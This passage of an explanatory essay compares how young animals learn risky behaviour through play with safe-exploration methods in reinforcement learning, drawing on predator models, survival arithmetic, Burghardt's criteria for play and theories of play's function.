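# Play and safe exploration: how animals and machines learn new behaviour without fatal mistakes

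## Why learning by trial and error can be fatal

Many animals and machines learn by trial and error. They act, notice what follows, and do more of what turned out well. A learner makes its worst mistakes at the start, when it knows least, and some mistakes are fatal. Exploration means gaining information by trying actions or inspecting things when the results are uncertain. Safe exploration is arranged so that fatal outcomes are impossible or very unlikely during learning. Animals may explore safely through play (roughly, repeated and self-rewarding behaviour that does not fully serve its usual function) and through the protection and staged teaching that parents give. Engineers let machines practise in simulators or limit what the machines may try.

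Young animals and learning machines differ in most respects, and how well a solution for one works for the other is an open question. But they share the same problem, which a single example can illustrate.

### A young predator and its prey

Lions hunt elephants, wolves hunt elk and bison, and pythons eat porcupines. All of these prey can injure a predator, and no predator starts out skilled. Rajendra and Gokhale (2026) model this situation in *Optimizing play for learning risky behaviour*. The predator's energy ranges from zero, at which it dies, to a maximum. When it searches, it meets either safe or dangerous prey. Safe prey is always caught and yields a little energy. Dangerous prey yields much more, but an attack on it succeeds only with some probability, and a failed attack injures the predator, which then spends energy and time recovering. The predator can tell the two kinds apart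 but does not know at first which are worth attacking.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with learning which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. In its terms, the predator's energy level is its *state*. Its *actions* are to attack any prey it meets, only dangerous prey, or only safe prey. It receives a *reward* of 1 when it reaches maximum energy and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as attacking any prey when hungry and only the big prey when well fed. An *episode* is one run of the task, which here lasts until the predator reaches maximum energy or dies.

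Only the top energy level pays, so every other level has value only through the chance of getting from there to the top. The predator keeps an estimate of that value for each action at each energy level, and the estimates begin as random numbers. After every step it compares the old estimate with what the step has just revealed, and corrects it by a fraction of the difference:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (what the outcome indicates − old estimate)

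The number α is the learning rate. If α is 0.1, the current estimate is 0.5 and the outcome points to 0.8, the new estimate is 0.53. Rajendra and Gokhale point out that dopamine neurons in the midbrain of rodents, primates and humans signal a difference between expected and received reward much like the one this rule uses.

A predator that always took the action with the highest estimate would *exploit* what it knew, but it could get stuck. One unlucky kick from the first dangerous prey it met might lower its estimate for attacking so much that it never attacked such prey again, even where doing so would be better in the long run. So it must sometimes *explore* by trying actions that look worse. The model uses a common, simple rule called ε-greedy, in which the predator nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate but, with a small probability ε, picks one at random.

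When the predator in the model dies, the episode ends and a new one begins at a random energy level, but the predator keeps everything it has learned. This is a reasonable way to find out what a learner would come to do with enough experience, although a real cub that dies has no further chance to use what it learned.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Much of the theory of exploration also assumes that mistakes can be undone. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) traced this to an assumption called ergodicity, under which a learner can get from any state to any other by some policy. If that holds, the learner can eventually recover from any mistake, so it can explore simply by favouring whatever it has seldom tried. The paper observed that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technicality, though it rarely holds in practice. For example, a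 robot helicopter that has crashed cannot fly back to where it started.

A fatal outcome is one from which the learner cannot recover: death, destruction, or a permanent loss of options. A skier who drops into a valley without a lift is unhurt but stuck. For machines, the term also covers irreparable harm to others, and *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) accordingly defines an error state as one that ends the learner's control with damage to itself or to anything outside it. Whether a mistake is fatal can depend on when it happens. In the predator model, an injury that only lowers a well-fed animal's energy reduces a starving animal's energy to zero.

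Random exploration copes badly with such states. García and Fernández note that a learner without prior knowledge has to visit an undesirable state before it can label it undesirable, which is too late if the state is fatal. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out that neither ε-greedy nor R-max, a method that assumes every unfamiliar action is excellent until it has been tested, tries to avoid danger. They add that a cleverer explorer might do more damage, because consistently following a bad plan can be worse than an occasional random slip.

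Even a very careful learner cannot be sure of avoiding fatal mistakes without help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". A learner must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with nothing to distinguish them beforehand. It cannot try both, and no method of choosing can guarantee the good result. Some theoretical work avoids this problem by comparing the learner only with the best it could do from its current situation. By that standard, a learner in Hell performs perfectly, because all its remaining options are equally bad. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a more general negative result for learners that cannot rule out any computable environment in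 advance.

These results concern learners that know nothing, but in the real world there are usually clues. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. Choosing the safer option takes very little prior knowledge. Some lessons are also more dangerous than others. *Social learning through associative processes* contrasts a young rabbit, which must run from a predator the first time it meets one, with a young fox, which can refine its hunting over many attempts. The predator in the running example can learn as the fox does when its prey is safe, but when its prey is dangerous, its situation is much closer to the rabbit's.

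### The arithmetic of survival

Even a small risk of death adds up quickly over repeated attempts. If each attempt carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of surviving *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small.

| Risk of death per attempt | Alive after 100 attempts | Alive after 500 | Alive after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | practically none |
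| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

If each attempt carries a 1% risk of death, half of all learners will be dead by the 69th attempt. A skill that needs practice can easily take five hundred attempts, and learning algorithms often need far more.

The table uses a constant risk, but a learner's risk falls with practice. Suppose a predator runs a 1% risk of death on each of its first hundred attacks and, after learning, 0.01% on each of the next four hundred. About 35% of such predators survive all five hundred attacks, and nearly all the deaths occur in the first hundred. If something had kept the risk at 0.01% from the start, 95% would have survived. That difference is much of the reason to protect beginners. The comparison holds only if protected practice teaches as much as dangerous practice.

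Average rewards can hide the risk of a fatal mistake. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one for each time step on the way. The direct route takes 10 steps and leads through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. A detour takes 20 steps and is safe. The direct route looks better on average per trip, with about 89 points (99% of 90) against 80.

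That average, however, holds only if every destroyed robot is replaced. A single robot on the direct route completes an average of 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, worth about 8,900 points in all. A robot on the detour passes that total on its 112th trip and can keep going. Without replacements, the detour has the higher average total from the 23rd trip onward.

Baumann and colleagues distinguish the average reward over many learners from the average over one learner's long life. They call a reward process ergodic when the two averages are equal. The averages can differ if a learner can enter a state it can't leave, or if it has a run of losses, even when no single loss is fatal. In one coin game, a player stakes everything each round and either gains 50% or loses 40%. The mean wealth of all players grows by 5% a round, but a win and a loss together multiply a player's wealth by 1.5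 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical player's wealth shrinks towards zero. Proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned a losing policy in this game. Standard methods maximise the average over many runs, but a learner with only one life has reason to pursue a different goal.

### What a clean record is worth

A learner's own experience gives it little evidence about rare dangers, so it may not know to be more careful. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article written with surgeons in mind, restates a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983: after *n* attempts without an accident, the 95% upper bound on the risk per attempt is about 3/*n*. If the risk per attempt is *p*, the probability of *n* attempts without an accident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the largest *p* that keeps this probability at 5% or more. Setting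 (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

So a predator that has attacked a hundred times unharmed cannot rule out a 3% risk per attack. If the risk were 3%, its chance of surviving the next hundred attacks would be about one in twenty. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 attacks without harm.

Fatal risks are especially hard to judge from personal experience, because every living learner has survived so far. If a thousand novices each make a hundred attempts at something that carries a 1% risk of death on each attempt, about 366 will survive. Their records will look exactly like those of survivors who faced a risk a hundred times smaller. Only an observer who also counts the roughly 634 deaths can tell the two risks apart.

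The remedy is to use information from outside the learner's own record. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback compared Hanley's rule with Bayesian estimates, which combine the record with a prior, meaning what one believed beforehand. They found informative priors especially valuable when no accident has yet occurred, partly because different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions. They also warned against deliberately overestimating risk, since this can lead to poor decisions later. For example, a predator that treated all untested prey as deadly would avoid being kicked but might well starve.

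### Three ways to lower the danger

A learner's chance of dying on a given attempt depends on how likely it is to choose a hazardous action, how likely that action is to go wrong, and how likely the failure is to be fatal. Someone who wants to keep the learner alive can make failures survivable, prevent it from taking hazardous actions, or give it others' knowledge of the hazards so that it need not discover them itself. Plaut and colleagues sort the theoretical literature in a similar way, into work that assumes errors are recoverable, work that gives the learner prior knowledge of what is safe, and work that lets it ask for help.

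Play can make mistakes less harmful, because a clumsy move against a playmate is less dangerous than the same move against a real opponent. Parents can also reduce the danger. Meerkats, for instance, give their pups dead or disabled scorpions. In a simulator, a crash wastes only computing time. Safety limits restrict what a learner can do. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a learning helicopter that engineers program to override its own policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Engineers often combine simulators with limits, because a machine that must keep adapting eventually has to learn in the real world. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) call safe exploration "a key requirement" for learning beyond controlled settings.

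Using knowledge gained by others is the oldest way to avoid fatal mistakes, since evolution supplies some of that knowledge. Lindström, Selbing and Olsson (2016), in *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*, simulated populations of a hundred learners that chose repeatedly among ten options. Up to seven of the options were dangerous, and choosing a dangerous option killed the learner half the time. Learners could inherit a bias for or against each option, watch another learner's choice and its result, or adopt a parent's estimates of the options. A learner could not learn from its own death, but watching another die made it greatly lower its estimate of the option that learner had chosen. Both inherited wariness and learning from others evolved, often together. The simulation overstates the benefits of social learning, as Lindström and colleagues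 acknowledge, because copying carried no penalty and was always accurate.

Each way of lowering the danger has a drawback. In the same simulations, inherited wariness raised survival but made the learners less efficient at finding food. Limits on action can rule out good actions as well as bad ones. García and Fernández, whose method adds small random variations to a safe but mediocre policy, point out that with no variation the helicopter never crashes but never improves either. Hand-written limits also protect only against dangers the designer has thought of, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every way a machine could fail at running a power grid. Making mistakes less harmful has a drawback that is easier to miss. A cub that never gets badly hurt when it bungles an attack may learn that dangerous prey is always worth attacking, which is true where it grew up but may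 not be true elsewhere.

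## What counts as play, and how it differs from exploration

Observers have often disagreed about what counts as play. Young cockroaches, for example, compete in ways that resemble fighting but lack its usual results. Pellis and Pellis point out in *Play Behavior* (2017) that researchers have not counted this as play, though nearly everyone would if two kittens did it. Some researchers also took the wrestling of young laboratory rats for immature aggression, until it became clear that wrestling and aggression involve different movements and brain mechanisms.

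### Burghardt's five criteria

To make such judgements less subjective, the ethologist Gordon Burghardt proposed five criteria in *The Genesis of Animal Play* (2005), all of which a behaviour must meet to count as play.

1. The behaviour is incompletely functional where it occurs. A kitten that pounces on a ball of wool gets nothing to eat. A gosling that has strayed and runs back to its parents fails this test, because the run does its job.
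2. It is voluntary or rewarding in itself. Rats come to prefer a place where they have played with other rats, according to a review by St John Wallis, Mendl and colleagues (2025), *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor*. A foal that gallops because a dog is chasing it fails.
3. It differs in form from the ordinary version of the behaviour, or appears earlier in life. Chimpanzees pirouette when they play, a movement that they use for nothing else. A chimpanzee walking to a fruit tree at its normal pace fails.
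4. The animal repeats it, though not always in the same way. Puppies that chase each other round a yard by ever-changing routes meet this criterion. A single stumble doesn't, and neither does the pacing of a caged animal that follows the same path all day.
5. The animal is healthy and relaxed when it starts. A well-fed otter juggling a pebble on a quiet bank passes, and a frightened mouse darting about a bare box fails.

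Animals can meet the criteria narrowly or by a wide margin, which makes it easier to recognise play in species very unlike ourselves. But Pellis and Pellis find two of the criteria hard to apply. Adults of some species play for immediate benefits, such as easing social tension, so their play is partly functional. Severe stress suppresses play, but mild or moderate stress can increase it, so it is unclear how relaxed an animal has to be.

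Young animals also often show incomplete behaviour when they are not playing. *Play fighting revisited* (2024), a review, gives the examples of chicks' first attempts at dust bathing and infant mice's first attempts to groom their faces. These movements are incomplete because the animals are immature, which is why Burghardt requires all five criteria together.

### Locomotor, object and social play

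Researchers usually divide animal play into three forms. In locomotor play, an animal runs, jumps, kicks or twists on its own. In object play, it carries, throws, tears or handles an object in some other way. In social play, two or more animals, usually of the same species, chase or wrestle each other or act out parts of courtship or caring for young.

Dividing play into object, social and locomotor play can separate similar behaviour, because the category depends on what the animal plays with. A cat may stalk and pounce with the same movements it uses in hunting, but this counts as object play if the target is a toy and social play if it is another cat. The division can also group different kinds of behaviour together. The leaps and sudden turns of young hoofed animals resemble their escapes from predators, whereas a chimpanzee's pirouettes resemble nothing useful, yet both count as locomotor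 play. The movements probably matter more than the label in working out what a young animal could learn from playing.

### Play and investigation

In reinforcement learning, "exploration" has a broad sense that would include much play, but animal behaviour researchers often use the word more narrowly, to mean inspecting something unfamiliar. The psychologist Corinne Hutt called this *investigation*.

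Špinka, Newberry and Bekoff (2001), in *Mammalian Play*, separate play from exploration in the narrower sense of investigating something strange. An investigating animal is wary, and what it learns helps it avoid trouble. Play follows once the thing seems harmless, and it teaches the animal how to get out of trouble. Playing animals even seek out mild trouble through *self-handicapping*, in which they deliberately give up some control over their movements or put themselves at a disadvantage, then recover. A cub that sniffs at a porcupine from a distance is investigating, while one that flings itself at its brother, lands on its back and scrambles up again is playing.

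Hutt's best-known experiment, reprinted in Bruner, Jolly and Sylva's *Play* (1976), shows investigation turning into play. Thirty children aged three to five each had six ten-minute sessions in a room with five familiar toys and a new object, a red metal box with a lever. For some children the lever rang a bell and sounded a buzzer, and for others it made no noise. The children with the silent box lost interest from one session to the next. Those with the noisy box handled it more and more until the fifth session, but the way they handled it changed. At first they looked at it while they felt it, with intent faces. Later they patted the lever while looking elsewhere, or ran around with a toy truck and rang the bell each time they passed.

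Hutt summed up the difference as two questions, quoted in *Young Children's Interaction with Science Exhibits* (Rennie and McClafferty, 1997). A child who is investigating seems to ask "what can this object do?", and a child who is playing seems to ask "What can I do with this object?" Hutt thought that any new learning during play was accidental. Rennie and McClafferty describe two girls at a museum exhibit that moved balls along conveyors. One inspected the whole system but hardly touched it, and later drew all but one of its parts in the right order. The other put ball after ball on the same conveyor and drew very little of the rest. Two children are too few to generalise from, and a drawing tests knowledge of the machine rather than skill in using it, so it would miss much of what play might teach.

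Investigating an object before playing with it, which is the usual order, also makes play safer. One boy in Hutt's study started a game early and never found the buzzer. He came to no harm, but a cub that started playing with a porcupine too soon could get quills in its face.

The boundary between play and exploration is not sharp, though. Whenever Hutt's children found a new feature of the box, they stopped playing and investigated again. Špinka and colleagues themselves say that fairly new or unpredictable things often prompt play. Brain research partly supports the distinction. *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* describes one system in the mammalian brain that drives exploration and another that drives rough-and-tumble play, with some overlap. But this evidence concerns social play, and the boundary is hardest to draw when an animal is alone with an object.

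A rival view is that play is a by-product of exploration. As St John Wallis and colleagues report, Sakumi Iki proposed in 2025 that play evolved out of curiosity, meaning a search for information with no goal set beforehand. *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* (Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that monkeys act on such curiosity. In two experiments, Japanese macaques could press either of two buttons on a touchscreen to make a puppet pop up from behind a hedge, with no food or other reward. One button made the puppet's position moderately unpredictable. The other made it almost fixed in the first experiment and random in the second. The monkeys chose the moderately unpredictable button more often than in sessions with no puppet, by 9.6 percentage points in the first experiment and 13.5 in the second. Only eight monkeys in the first experiment and five in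 the second pressed often enough to be included, and the first shift was too small to detect without the comparison sessions. The monkeys repeated an uncertain event for its own sake, as often happens in play, but the experiments did not test whether they were playing or how play evolved.

Play often looks like a poor way to gather information, which is a problem for the by-product view. The cognitive scientist Laura Schulz (2025), in *Play*, loosely defines play as "the willing pursuit of seemingly unnecessary costs" for idiosyncratic ends. A child who hops to the door on one leg learns nothing about the door that she wouldn't have learned by walking. Iki's proposal could still be right about the origin of play, because a behaviour that began as a side effect of curiosity may have changed a great deal since. But the proposal gives no reason to treat play and curiosity as the same thing now.

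### Practice, fighting and "self-play"

Deliberate practice also involves repetition, but its purpose is to get better at something. Hutt grouped skill-building, such as learning to throw a hoop, with investigation and problem-solving, because the child is working towards a result and dislikes interruption. Everyday language blurs this difference. People "play" competitive sports, but the ethologist Patrick Bateson remarks that they rarely do so playfully. An animal may still improve through play without aiming to.

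Play fighting is harder to tell from serious fighting because the animals do compete, but what they compete for can distinguish the two. Rats in a serious fight try to bite each other's face, lower back and flanks, whereas in play they try to nuzzle the nape of the neck, which males also touch during courtship. If the other rat fails to defend its nape, the attacker nuzzles it briefly and leaps away.

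Many species, however, use the same movements and aim at the same targets in play as in serious fights, but show more restraint in play. *Play fighting revisited* describes several kinds of restraint, including two forms of self-handicapping. Some rodents and primates attack in play without guarding themselves, so the partner can easily strike back. Degus, a South American rodent, kick hard enough to hurl the other animal to the ground both in play and in serious fights. In a serious fight, the degu then rushes in to bite, but in play it usually waits for its partner to get up.

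Restraint lets the animals switch roles, so the one on top is soon underneath. One partner often wins more than the other, depending on species, sex and rank, although an early theory held that each should win half the time. Completely one-sided relationships do not last. Pigs come closest to playing simply to win. A young warty pig with the upper hand keeps attacking until the other submits or runs away, and in about 30% of cases the loser then attacks the winner. Young pigs probably escape serious injury mainly because their weapons are still undeveloped, so the same roughness would be more dangerous when they are older.

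Play signals help prevent misunderstandings. Gorillas make particular faces while wrestling, and many monkeys have an open-mouthed "play face". Bruner and colleagues report that Stephen Miller, studying films of wild baboons, found that when one youngster missed another's signal to play, a skilled and serious fight broke out. Once both had seen the signal, the fight became a clownish imitation. So mistakes in social play do little harm partly because the other animal recognises the game and holds back.

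In computer science, *self-play* is a form of competitive training. A program learns a game such as chess or Go by playing repeatedly against copies of itself, and the results shape its policy. The copies have no need to hold back or signal that the contest is friendly, and the training serves the fixed goal of winning. Self-play therefore has more in common with deliberate practice than with two cubs wrestling. Whether any artificial agent could meet Burghardt's criteria for play is a separate question.

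### Hard cases

Octopuses are a good test because they are solitary and only distantly related to the mammals and birds in which people first recognised play. Jarmoluk and Pelled (2025), in *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses*, kept nine wild-caught adults in separate tanks and fed them shrimp in test tubes. Only the three that learned to unscrew the cap got a loose cap to handle. All three let it drift off in the current, caught it, pulled it in and released it again. Jarmoluk and Pelled counted this as play only if the octopus repeated the sequence more than five times in a row, and called two to five repetitions "play-like".

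The behaviour fits the criteria well. The cap gave the octopuses no food, nobody made them handle it, and they turned to it only after eating. This looks different from catching prey, which an octopus eats at once. The shrimp that had come with the cap is unlikely to explain their interest, because they ignored the tube, which had also come with shrimp and also floated. Still, Jarmoluk and Pelled saw only eight instances, five of them by one animal. The three octopuses that played were among the bolder ones, and all nine lived in captivity, with regular meals and no predators.

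*Patterns of object play behaviour and its functional implications* (Bapat, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) reports on ravens that fly free around a wildlife park in the Austrian Alps. Object play occurred in 12% of 3,257 short observations of 163 marked birds. It became rarer with age, but about half of the adults did it at least once. So ravens also play with objects outside captivity, although these birds regularly take food from the zoo animals' enclosures and may have an easier life than most ravens.

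It is less clear whether all of it was play. In a second set of observations, covering 488 bouts by 35 ravens, a bout began whenever a marked bird started handling an object, so some of those birds may have been investigating the object rather than playing with it. The study also counted caching, or hiding an object, as object play. Hiding food to eat later is fully functional, so it fails Burghardt's first criterion. Hiding a stick seems to meet that criterion, but ravens may also use caching to find out how other ravens behave, in which case hiding a stick has an immediate use too. Of the 88 bouts with caching, 14 involved another raven. Bapat and colleagues could not tell whether object play serves mainly to explore things or to deal with other birds.

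A kitten with a half-dead mouse is harder to classify. If the kitten is hungry, or afraid of being bitten, it is not relaxed. If its batting wears out a mouse that can still bite, the batting helps it hunt. But if a well-fed kitten repeatedly releases a helpless mouse and catches it again with exaggerated leaps, then wanders off without eating it, the behaviour meets all five criteria. The same kitten may go from hunting to play and back within a minute, so an observer has to judge each stretch of behaviour separately.

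A young songbird sings quietly and variably for weeks before its song settles into the adult form. This early song does not attract a mate or defend a territory, and the bird repeats it with variations, often when nothing threatens it. By these criteria the song qualifies as play, but so might a chick's clumsy dust bathing, which may just be the best the chick can do. Evidence that the young bird finds singing rewarding in itself would help settle the question. Without that evidence, "practice" is the safer word, though it need not imply that the bird intends to improve.

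### If play is not one kind of thing

The criteria identify play, but they do not show that all play has the same cause or use. Pellis and Pellis give several reasons to doubt that it does. Rodents commonly show locomotor and social play but little or no object play. Species with more complex social play tend to have simpler locomotor play. The different forms also peak at different ages, and an individual that does a lot of one form does not usually do more of the others.

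Different forms of play can appear to mix by accident. A gosling running back to its parents may bump into a sibling and scuffle with it briefly, and an observer who only tallied movements might record locomotor play turning into social play. Japanese macaques, however, combine objects and playmates in ways that Pellis and Pellis accept as a true blend of object and social play.

Burghardt's account of how play evolved allows for such differences. Simple play may appear wherever young animals have food, spare energy, protection and time, even if it does them no good. Where play is useful, natural selection can make it more frequent or more elaborate, and this can happen separately in different lineages.

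A benefit found for one form of play in one species is weak evidence that other forms of play, or other species, show the same benefit. If play fighting did nothing for one species, it might still help another that fights differently. A young predator that wrestles its littermates, gallops in circles and chews on sticks may be learning something different from each activity, or learning from only one.

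## What play might be for

Play uses a young animal's energy and distracts it from watching for predators. Natural selection should have removed play unless it brings some benefit or does too little harm to matter. According to several explanations, the animal learns something from play, such as adult skills, ways of recovering from accidents, new behaviour, or facts about the world and itself. Other explanations don't involve learning. Only some of these explanations make play a form of safe exploration, because an animal can play safely without exploring anything.

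### Practice for adult life

The best-known explanation is that play is practice. The philosopher Karl Groos set it out in *The Play of Animals* (1898). An animal could in principle inherit a complete skill, as a queen bee inherits the flight that she makes only once. But Groos thought that complete instincts hold back intelligence, and that in the higher animals intelligence eventually achieves more than instinct can. Selection then favours unfinished instincts, which each animal completes through experience.

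An instinct that still needs practice is of little use when an animal first depends on it. Groos imagined a tiger that had never practised springing and seizing before its parents stopped feeding it. It would feel the urge to creep up on prey and leap, but the prey would escape and the tiger would die. So selection favours animals whose instincts appear early, before survival depends on them. Groos concluded that youth may exist largely to allow this practice, writing that an animal "has a period of youth because he must play".

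If Groos was right, play should differ between species as adult life does, with young predators stalking and pouncing while young prey animals dodge and flee. Species that depend heavily on learning should play more than those with fixed instincts, and each form of play should come before the animal needs the skill. Animals that practise a skill more in play should also become better at it. *The practicality of practice* (Mallpress and Špinka, 2023) reports that studies have found this effect in some species but not in others.

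The tiger argument has a gap, however, because it compares a tiger that plays to one that gets no practice. A young tiger could also start hunting while its parents still feed it, when a failed hunt would not leave it starving, and real hunting should teach it more about hunting than wrestling a sibling does. So Groos needs another reason for the tiger to play. An obvious candidate is the danger that prey will fight back, but in his example the tiger dies because its prey gets away.

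### Training for the unexpected

Špinka and colleagues argue that play prepares animals for accidents. Any animal may suddenly slip, fall or get a fright, and a fixed routine is little help because every accident is different. The animal needs a range of movements for regaining control, and it must cope with the shock well enough to use them. In much of their play, animals get this experience by handicapping themselves. They exaggerate their movements, throw themselves off balance and give up good positions, as when a cub flings itself on its back, even though this looks like poor practice for any skill.

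Špinka and colleagues derive 24 predictions from this idea and compare them with those of four other hypotheses. One is that playing animals should switch rapidly between controlled movements, similar to those of serious behaviour, and movements in which they lose control. Another is that some species, and animals of some ages, should be unable to play this way because such switching demands a lot of the brain. Animals that play should also be better at recovering from a fall or coping with stress. If playful cubs were no better at hunting than unplayful ones, that would count against Groos's hypothesis but not against the idea that play is training for the unexpected.

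This kind of training cannot be perfectly safe, because an animal learns little about losing control unless it really loses it. But the surprises must be small enough to survive. Young goats frolic along cliffs, and young chimpanzees drop from high branches and catch lower ones on the way down.

### A source of new behaviour

The psychologist Jerome Bruner thought play was useful because so little depends on its outcome. In his essay on immaturity, published in the anthology by Bruner and colleagues, he argued that play lets an animal learn "in a less risky situation" and try combinations of actions that it would never try if it had to succeed. Bruner drew on work by Paul Schiller, who found that chimpanzees handled objects in more varied ways when there was no food to reach for. When Schiller rewarded them for playing, they played less.

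Trying combinations matters because many skills consist of parts. A chimpanzee fishes for termites by pushing a stick into their mound and drawing it out with the insects clinging to it. It has to choose a stick of the right length and stiffness, strip off the leaves, push it in and withdraw it at the right angle and speed. Young chimpanzees try out these parts separately, often where there are no termites. Flint, who was not yet three, pushed a grass stalk through the hairs on his leg. Fifi, an accomplished termite fisher, put the technique to a new use. On three occasions when the primatologist Jane Goodall had a banana in her trouser pocket, Fifi poked a long stalk into the pocket and sniffed the end.

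One view is that play produces varied behaviour and the animal later keeps whatever proves useful. According to Mallpress and Špinka, Patrick Bateson and Paul Martin described play as a source of innovation, and Robert Fagen had earlier used population genetics to work out when play that leads to innovation could evolve. In *Play, Playfulness, Creativity and Innovation*, Bateson (2014) lists "a protected context" among the marks of playful play, which he distinguishes from play that merges into aggression.

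If play is a source of new behaviour, playful animals should be better at solving unfamiliar problems, and new habits should often spread from the young. Bruner and colleagues describe Japanese macaques that learned to swim while playing, after people began putting out food for them near the sea. Some later swam to nearby islands. The young did not always invent the new habits, but they adopted them most readily.

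Evidence of this kind is hard to interpret. Most new combinations are presumably useless, so an animal might play for years before finding a useful one. Bruner and colleagues also describe Merlin, a chimpanzee who lost his mother in his third year and was still poor at termite fishing at four and a half. But Merlin had lost her example and protection as well as the chance to play beside her, so his case can't show which of these he needed to learn the skill.

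### Seeking information

Play may also give an animal knowledge it can use later. In an essay that Bruner and colleagues reprint, the ethologist Konrad Lorenz describes how a young raven deals with an unfamiliar object. It watches the object for days, strikes it once with its beak, and flees to a high perch to see what happens. It takes these precautions before turning the object over, tearing at it and finally hiding it. It is even more careful with living animals, which it approaches from behind.

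A raven examining something new uses the movements of hunting, but it is not looking for a meal. Young ravens are most curious just after they leave the nest, while their parents still feed them. A very hungry raven goes straight to food it already knows, whereas a moderately hungry one will usually ignore a titbit while it examines something new. What it learns may become useful much later, for example when it covers hidden food with an object it once found to be inedible.

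Much of this is investigation in the narrow sense, not play. But Lorenz thought that curiosity and play both require what the psychologist Bally called "a field released from tension", meaning a situation in which the animal has no urgent needs. An animal can also learn about itself. Mallpress and Špinka include self-assessment among the proposed functions of play, and a cub that leaps between rocks finds out how far it can jump.

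If animals play to gain information, they should prefer things they can still learn about, and the way they play should suit what they don't know. The psychologists Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson found this in 11-month-old babies in 2015. Babies who had seen a toy apparently pass through a wall tended to bang it, while those who had seen a toy apparently float tended to drop it. Play for practice should look different, because an animal perfecting a movement has to keep repeating it long after the result stops being surprising.

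### Which of these describe safe exploration

Bruner's explanation comes closest to safe exploration, because it includes both low stakes and untried actions. The "training for the unexpected" explanation also fits, because an animal is exploring in the broad sense when it gives up control without knowing how it will land and learns from the result.

Play as Groos describes it is safer than serious behaviour but hardly exploratory. Instinct supplies the movements and the animal perfects them, so a tiger cub could get all the practice Groos had in mind without trying anything new. Information-seeking is exploration by definition, but it need not be safe. Natural selection could favour a dangerous form of curiosity if the knowledge were valuable enough. Lorenz's ravens stay safe because they are cautious and their parents look after them.

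### Explanations that need no learning

Groos argued against the theory that animals play because they have energy to spare, which he traced to the poet Friedrich Schiller and the philosopher Herbert Spencer. He considered the theory valuable but inadequate, and doubted that an animal always needs surplus energy to play. Spare energy might explain why a kitten runs about, but not why it stalks a ball as if the ball were prey.

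Burghardt's surplus resource model of how play evolved is broader because it also counts time and protection as resources. This would explain why play is so common among young mammals, which have a reliable supply of milk, and why captive animals seem to play more than wild ones. Useless play might persist even when food is limited. Mallpress and Špinka describe a simulation by Auerbach, Kanarek and Burghardt in which most animals foraged or rested, but a mutant type sometimes played instead of resting. Play brought no direct benefit, yet it became established in a small part of the population. The players apparently used up the shared food faster, which harmed the others.

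Play could also be a by-product of some useful behaviour. Dolphins that blow bubbles to trap fish, for example, may also blow them when there are no fish around. A by-product can persist under natural selection if it does little harm, so this explanation is less plausible the more time and energy play takes, or the more dangerous it is.

Play may also advertise good condition, which it could do even if the player learned nothing. Hungry, sick, injured and stressed animals play less, so a predator might benefit from avoiding a lively fawn, and a potential mate might prefer a playful partner. If so, animals should play where others can easily see them.

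Play may also help animals form bonds, settle their ranks without injury and cooperate later. If so, animals should play with those they need to get along with, including as adults. Adult play is more common in species that hunt in packs than in those that don't. But social bonding cannot explain solitary play, as Mallpress and Špinka point out. Bonding and exploration can also happen together. For example, two young males that wrestle may learn which is stronger at much less risk than in a serious fight.

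Animals stop playing when they are starving or frightened, but nearly all these explanations predict this, so it does little to help us choose between them. Several may be true at once. Play that began as a by-product could have become useful practice, and the same wrestling match could strengthen a friendship and improve both animals' balance.

### A model of when play pays

Mallpress and Špinka ask why an animal should play when it could start early on the real task, a question Groos left open. (Špinka had also helped develop the idea of training for the unexpected.) In their model, foraging is better practice than play, uses less energy and brings in food. Play's only advantage over foraging is that it is safer.

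The model follows a young mammal for 200 time steps, from when it can first move about on its own until sexual maturity. The animal's state consists of its energy (0 to 300 units), its ability (0 to 100 points) and the current time step. At each step, it forages, plays or rests in the time left after meeting its basic needs. The default values are as follows.

| Activity | Energy cost | Risk of being killed by a predator | Chance of gaining one point of ability |
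|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 | 0.002 | 0.8 |
| Playing | 3 | 0.0002 | 0.5 |
| Resting | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 |

Foraging brings in 5 units of energy with a probability of 0.7, so the animal gains an average of 1.5 units after subtracting the energy it uses. For the first 50 steps, its parent also gives it 3 units with a probability of 0.7. The animal dies if its energy runs out or a predator catches it. It scores 1 if it reaches step 200 with at least 150 units, and 0 otherwise.

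Mallpress and Špinka find the best choices by *stochastic dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the end. Suppose the animal has one step left and 148 units of energy. If it rests or plays, it will finish below 150 and score nothing. If it forages, it has a 70% chance of finding food and finishing with 151, so foraging is best. With 152 units, it can rest, finish with 151 and avoid nearly all the danger.

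These calculations give the value of every state one step before the end, which is the chance of eventual success if the animal chooses well. The same method then gives the values two steps before the end, and so on back to the start. After parental feeding has stopped, for example, the value of playing is

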